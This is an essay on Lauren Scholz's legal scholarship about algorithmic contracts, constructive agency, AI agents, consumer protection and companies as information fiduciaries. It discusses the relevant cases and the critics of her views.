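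Martha Ertman, who reviewed the draft for Jotwell in February 2017, thought Scholz had argued convincingly that algorithms are like servants. Ertman expected the theory to stop banks from blaming their code for losses and to give them a reason to monitor it. She described algorithms as "quasi-animate" and invoked respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. But Scholz's proposal is narrower, since it concerns how contracts form and does not treat algorithms as legal persons.

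In 2017 Scholz claimed that "many" black box contracts were enforceable. She put her conclusion more firmly on Oxford Law Blogs (2018), saying that algorithmic contracts between businesses are enforceable because the algorithm is the company's constructive agent. In *Algorithms and Contract Law* (2019), she blamed inconsistent court decisions on generalists' confusion about the technology and offered constructive agency as a rule generalists could apply. The finished chapter (2020) calls the American economy's move from form contracts to algorithmic ones "as subtle as it has been thorough".

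Shawn Bayern, her colleague at Florida State, disagrees with her in the next chapter of the same Cambridge handbook, *Algorithms, Agreements, and Agency* (2020). He argues that most agency rules fit poorly with software that lacks intent, understanding and legal personality, and he would look to people's agreements instead. Two firms could, for example, sign a master contract in which each promises to honour orders from its own program. This approach is simpler than constructive agency and easily accounts for Scholz's gap-fillers. It helps less when the firms whose programs deal with each other have no earlier agreement, unless a court is willing to find one in their use of the programs.

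### Courts and lawmakers since 2017

The main test in court was Singapore's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had reversed automated trades after an error in its software gave the trading firm B2C2 a windfall. Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, a defence that depends on what one party knew about the other's error. The Court of Appeal therefore had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make the contract. A majority found Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a report by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

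The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge, reasoning that algorithms generally do only what their programmers set them to do, according to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*. The trial court had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software. The appeal court extended that period up to when the contract was made, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains.

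This approach is close to the tool view, and it worked because the programs were deterministic: the same inputs always produced the same outputs. Scholz also thought that ordinary law could handle predictable algorithms, so the case is consistent with her view. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses the systems that *Quoine* did not cover, which run without human involvement and can respond differently to the same input. People may be unable to follow the logic of even a deterministic program. A neural network may give the same answer every time and still be a black box, in which case a court would learn very little from the programmer's knowledge.

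In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website. Scholz would also want the firm to answer for its software, but the tribunal did not need agency law to reach that result.

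Legislators have not adopted her theory either. The sponsors of the Uniform Commercial Code added a definition of electronic agents in 2003, then withdrew it after opposition from states and industry. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law produced a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. A United Nations background paper from that year starts from the same tension that had troubled Scholz, that contracts rest on expressions of will while businesses increasingly use machine learning to automate contracting.

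### The debate over AI agents

AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks such as booking flights with little supervision, have made the question more urgent. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, argues that the law has no reason to enforce the output of language models cut off from human intent. Hoffman agrees with much of the theory but thinks courts will mostly see cases in which a firm authorised the agent but not the transaction. Scholz's black box negotiators raise this same problem. Hoffman warns that if "my agent did it, not me" became a defence, firms would deploy agents more aggressively. According to AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, he and Bridget McCormack expect courts to fall back on doctrines designed for other purposes, with costly and unpredictable results.

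Kolt cites Scholz but uses agency law only to analyse problems with AI agents, such as hidden information and doubtful loyalty, and does not decide whether it legally applies to them. Kolt describes an "apparent consensus" that it does not apply, but lists scholars on both sides. One of them, Simon Chesterman, raises a serious difficulty for Scholz. A principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law may let firms avoid liability when their software behaves most unpredictably.

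Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would use agency law only by analogy. They think it is a mistake to equate software with human agents, and fear that doing so could give software legal personality and shield the people behind it from liability. That concern applies less to Scholz, whose constructive agents have no legal personality. Desai and Riedl would rather treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, partly through the interfaces that connect an agent to other software. For example, a spending limit in such an interface could stop some trades before anyone had to ask whether the firm had authorised them.

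## Consumer contracts, loyalty and general rules

Scholz's theory of constructive agency explains why an algorithm's deals should bind the firm that uses it, which is a separate question from whether they should bind the other party. In *Toward a Consumer Contract Law for an Algorithmic Age*, her 2018 essay for the Oxford law faculty's blog, she argued that courts should readily enforce algorithmic contracts between businesses but may have grounds to refuse to enforce some of those made with consumers.

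### Businesses and consumers

Her case for enforcing contracts between businesses depends on their ability to protect themselves. A company that loses money through another company's algorithm usually has the means and the incentive to sue, so firms have a reason to watch their algorithms and to agree in advance who will bear a loss. Their standard forms also tend to suit the firms that regularly do business in an industry, even if nobody at a particular firm has read them.

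Consumers know less about the terms and cannot change them, while the company may know a lot about each consumer. Scholz also argues on moral grounds that people, unlike companies, have some rights they cannot sign away by contract, and that a liberal democracy should care whether people control their own choices. The Uniform Commercial Code already makes a similar distinction, with some rules that apply only to merchants.

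In *Fiduciary Boilerplate* (2020), Scholz later cited evidence supporting the distinction between businesses and consumers. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found mandatory arbitration clauses, which keep disputes out of court, in more than three-quarters of the consumer contracts they examined, but in less than a tenth of the contracts the same firms negotiated with other parties. But Scholz also cited Omri Ben-Shahar and James White, who found that car-industry supply contracts were more one-sided where one company had more economic power. A café owner who buys stock through a large platform may be no better able to negotiate or sue than the café's customers. The distinction is easier to apply than a test of bargaining power, but it treats the café owner like a large company.

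### Testing a personalised price

The 2018 essay names three existing doctrines that might protect consumers: undue influence, incapacity and unconscionability. It doesn't apply them to a particular consumer's purchase, and its example of a price that varies by user is a company buying something on Amazon.

Suppose an airline usually charges $300 for a flight. Its algorithm infers from a customer's searches and past bookings that her father is in hospital and that she buys quickly when anxious. The airline offers her a seat for $900, and she accepts.

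Undue influence is the improper use of power or trust to replace another person's free choice, and it lets the victim cancel the contract. Scholz thinks an algorithm's greater processing power, combined with knowledge of a consumer's vulnerabilities, could qualify. Her definition requires enough control that the person would not otherwise have acted. The airline exploited the customer's fear but did not cause it, and she might have paid $900 to a seller that knew nothing about her. The claim would be stronger if the algorithm had also hidden cheaper flights or shown a false deadline.

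Scholz's 2020 article cites an experiment by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz that suggests how much such tactics can matter. With a neutral design, 11% of participants accepted an identity theft protection plan. The share rose to 26% with mildly manipulative screens and 42% with aggressive ones. The experiment did not test prices tailored to each person, and a tactic can be effective without legally being undue influence.

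The airline might also reply that none of its employees meant to exploit a sick man's daughter. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that, because current AI agents lack human intentions, the law should attribute intentions to the programs or apply objective standards of conduct. A court could then judge what the pricing system did to the customer, regardless of what anyone at the airline intended.

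Incapacity fits less well because the doctrine protects children and people whose mental condition prevents them from understanding a transaction, and this customer understood the fare. Scholz suggests comparing the consumer's capacity with the algorithm's. No human buyer could match a system that processes millions of bookings, so this comparison would cast doubt on almost every automated sale, including fair ones.

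Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract. Scholz points to its procedural side, which concerns how the parties reached their agreement. The airline concealed its reason for the price, but the customer could see the price itself. If she could easily have checked a rival's fare, her case is weak. It is stronger if every airline was tailoring its prices and she had no usual fare to compare with hers. Courts generally also look for harsh terms, and being charged triple the normal fare would help her show them.

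Even if she wins, cancelling the contract may not help her much. Before the flight, she would get her $900 back but lose her seat. After the flight, she would want the extra $600 back, so the court would have to decide what a fair price was.

Scholz presents the three doctrines as a research agenda and does not choose among them. She says she has no specific framework for deciding which contracts should fail. In her view, the aim is to reduce exploitation without blocking deals that benefit both sides.

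Personalised prices can be among those deals. A student who can afford only $150 would not fly at the standard fare. If filling an empty seat costs the airline $40, a personal price of $150 lets the student fly and earns the airline $110. The essay does not consider buyers like this. It warns that "perfect market discrimination" by powerful firms would cause major market failure. In textbook economics, however, a seller that charged each buyer the most that buyer would pay would make every sale that could benefit both sides. The seller would keep the entire gain, which is a problem of fairness more than of lost trade.

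Scholz's warning that data processing can perpetuate discrimination against vulnerable groups is a better reply, because it casts doubt on whether poorer people would get the discounts. Some evidence comes from Meirav Furth-Matzkin's field experiment in about a hundred Chicago shops, which she discusses in 2020. Shops often accepted returns that their written policies let them refuse, especially when customers complained after a first refusal. Furth-Matzkin warned that this could favour better-off people, who tend to be more insistent. The experiment involved shop staff, not pricing algorithms, but it is a reason not to assume that flexible treatment helps the poor. In the airline case, a rule against using distress to raise a price would protect the daughter without affecting the student's discount.

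### Companies as fiduciaries

Undue influence, incapacity and unconscionability all focus on the moment of agreement. In *Fiduciary Boilerplate*, Scholz wanted courts to ask instead how the company had treated the consumer during the relationship. She presented an earlier version, *The New Consumer Boilerplate*, at the University of Michigan in April 2019. In its abstract, she called contract law's "talismanic use of assent" untenable. The finished article won her the Privacy Papers for Policymakers Award.

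A fiduciary has discretionary power over another person's important interests and must not abuse it. The law automatically treats some relationships, called status relationships, as fiduciary, such as that between lawyer and client. In other cases, a court must examine the facts to decide whether one person entrusted such power to another. Scholz wants the law to recognize the ongoing relationship between a consumer and a company as a new status relationship.

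She identifies several features of online transactions that support this. Consumers hand over personal data to get a service and depend on the company to protect that data. The technology is too complex and changes too quickly for them to monitor what the company does. The relationship continues after the first click, often under terms the company claims the right to rewrite. Companies also invite trust with statements such as "your privacy is important to us".

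When someone clicks "Register" on a social network, she both makes a contract and enters a fiduciary relationship. Buying a chocolate bar with cash at a petrol station creates no such relationship, because the shop gains no power over an important interest and neither side expects to deal with the other again. A company could avoid fiduciary status by showing that the parties did not intend an ongoing relationship, but it could not waive the duties in its standard terms.

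The main duties are loyalty and care. Loyalty bars the company from exploiting what the consumer has entrusted to it, and care requires the company to take reasonable steps to protect it. Scholz gives the example of a baby monitor that is easy to hack. Parents cannot distinguish it from a secure one when they buy it, so manufacturers have little incentive to compete on security. A duty of care would give them a reason to make the monitors secure. Breach of a fiduciary duty often leads to restitution, the remedy she also favours for privacy wrongs.

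Her approach would change how courts reason in data breach cases. A federal court in California allowed claims against Yahoo to proceed partly because of statements in its privacy policy, while other courts have read such statements narrowly. Scholz would treat these statements as evidence of a fiduciary relationship, but they would not decide the case. The court would ask whether consumers had to rely on the company to protect their data and whether the company had protected it carefully.

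Scholz says little about what loyalty would forbid. On one reading, the airline in the earlier example would be disloyal if it took data that a customer had supplied to manage her bookings and used it to triple her fare. Restitution would then return the extra $600 to the customer without cancelling the flight. But buyers and sellers always have opposing interests over price, so a court would need to say when ordinary bargaining becomes a breach. Scholz calls the content of the duties a "battleground" for later debate. She planned to address it in a manuscript, "The Internet of Fiduciaries", dated March 2020, but her CV of September 2025 lists no publication with that title.

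Scholz prefers fiduciary duties to unconscionability partly because she considers a right that depends on a court verdict "too little, too late". Fiduciary duties would apply from the start and could influence how companies handle complaints. But they would have little force if consumers could not sue over them. She expects these claims to escape arbitration clauses because the duties do not come from the contract, and relies on a 2002 Delaware Supreme Court decision. She acknowledges that other courts have sent fiduciary claims to arbitration when the clause was broad enough. Companies could respond by broadening their clauses.

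### Balkin and the critics

Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, had already proposed that some companies are "information fiduciaries". In his blog post *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), he used the idea to explain how the law might protect digital privacy without violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He later argued that these companies' duties come from the special power they gain by collecting and using people's information, and that this power justifies somewhat stricter regulation of how they use that information.

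Scholz bases the duties on the consumer relationship and defends them using contract and fiduciary law. She regards contracts as legal acts rather than speech, so the First Amendment matters less to her argument. She also places more emphasis on the gap between how well a consumer and a company's algorithm can process information. Because courts already have the power to recognise new fiduciary relationships, she thinks they could adopt her proposal without a statute.

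Scholz's version of the duty may not cover people who are not customers. She describes "shadow profiles", which companies build about people who have never signed up, and smart devices that record guests in someone else's home. A duty based on data collection could cover these people more easily. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) proposes such a duty for companies that collect and process human information.

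The main objection to both versions is that a company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, who may profit when it exploits its users. Scholz's narrow idea of loyalty partly answers this. In her view, fiduciaries need not be altruistic and may pursue their own interests in most ways, provided they do not misuse what the other person has entrusted to them. She quotes the trusts scholar John Langbein, who observed that professional trustees may seek their fortunes anywhere except in the trust's own assets. Many professional trustees are companies with shareholders, and they must still be loyal to the people whose money they manage.

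This works well for a storage service that charges a monthly fee and leaves its customers' files alone. It works much less well for a social network whose shareholders profit from the data that users entrust to it. Scholz does not think courts should exempt a business model for being important. Companies that find the duties too burdensome could ask legislators for relief. Her answer is coherent, but it means her proposal could be far more disruptive than her modest description of loyalty suggests.

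In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubted that Balkin's idea could deal with data insecurity, let alone with market dominance and businesses built on surveillance. They also feared that lawmakers who created fiduciary duties would probably not go on to tackle dominance. Scholz replied that courts could apply her version without using up political support for other reforms, though she accepted that market power might need separate legislation. Her reply is weaker if courts move slowly, because the state statutes she recommends to speed up the process would compete for legislators' attention.

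### General rules and new technologies

Scholz describes fiduciary duties as "technology-neutral", pointing out that doctors' basic duties to patients have not had to change with each advance in medicine. She had argued more broadly in 2018 that the law cannot cope with changing technology without general rules that make value judgments. In her view, judges and legislators who leave those judgments to technologists or powerful companies are giving up their own role.

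A lawyer applying an old rule to a new technology has to decide what the technology resembles. In *Big Data Is Not Big Oil* (2020), Scholz argued that the analogy between data and oil fails logically and is dangerous as a guide to law and policy. The data scientist Clive Humby called data "the new oil" in 2006, meaning that both need processing before they are useful, and business leaders and officials repeated the phrase.

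Oil is scarce, and two companies cannot refine the same barrel, whereas many companies can use the same data at once, and copying it leaves the original intact. Oil of the same grade is usually interchangeable, but medical records from Tampa cannot replace rainfall records from a farm in Iowa. The most important difference for Scholz is that valuable data is often about living people, who may have a claim to limit its use even if they do not own it. In the United States, a company that owns land also owns the oil it extracts, and she fears that talk of "data mining" leads people to assume that a company likewise owns whatever data it gathers, without anyone having to argue that it should.

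Her evidence for the analogy's influence is thin. She found the term "data mining" in 272 court cases, 35 regulations and 68 statutes, but no case or regulation that explicitly compared data to oil. She also concedes that computer scientists spoke of data mining before the comparison with oil became popular. The analogy does not always favour companies, either. Dennis Hirsch, whom she discusses, argued for regulation by comparing privacy harms to oil pollution.

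Scholz still thinks lawyers need analogies, which stop them from being paralysed by novelty and help them estimate how a rule will work. She considers intellectual property, personhood and salvage as analogies for data, and finds that each has limits. Her preference for general rules needs qualifying, because if data's links to people justify treating it differently from oil, the law must pay close attention to what it regulates. The two positions are compatible if general principles are applied in specific ways. For example, a doctor and a social network could both owe loyalty but would breach it differently.

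*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends a stricter version of this preference. It argues that the common law's general tools are the best way to govern technological change, and it proposes no new statute or regulatory scheme. Scholz is more willing to involve legislators and would welcome statutes that recognise consumer relationships as fiduciary and give examples of clear breaches.

She has also written two short essays on technology for the *University of Chicago Law Review Online*, "Indivisibilities in Technology Regulation" (2020) and "Two Cheers for Cyborgs" (2022). The first responds to Lee Fennell's book *Slices and Lumps*. It opens with the benefits of isolating configurations, or "lumps", in legal analysis and notes that a key characteristic of lumps is that they cannot be divided.

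Her CV lists more recent work on contracts and automation. Her chapter "Private Law and Algorithmic Governance" is in an Oxford University Press handbook dated 2025. She presented "Algorithmic Contracts and Remedies" at the Hebrew University in May 2024, soon after her Google DeepMind talk on AI agents and fiduciary duties. She presented "Peripheral Boilerplate" in Tel Aviv in 2019 and in Bristol in June 2024. The CV also lists "The Puzzle of Performance" for a conference at the University of British Columbia in November 2025.
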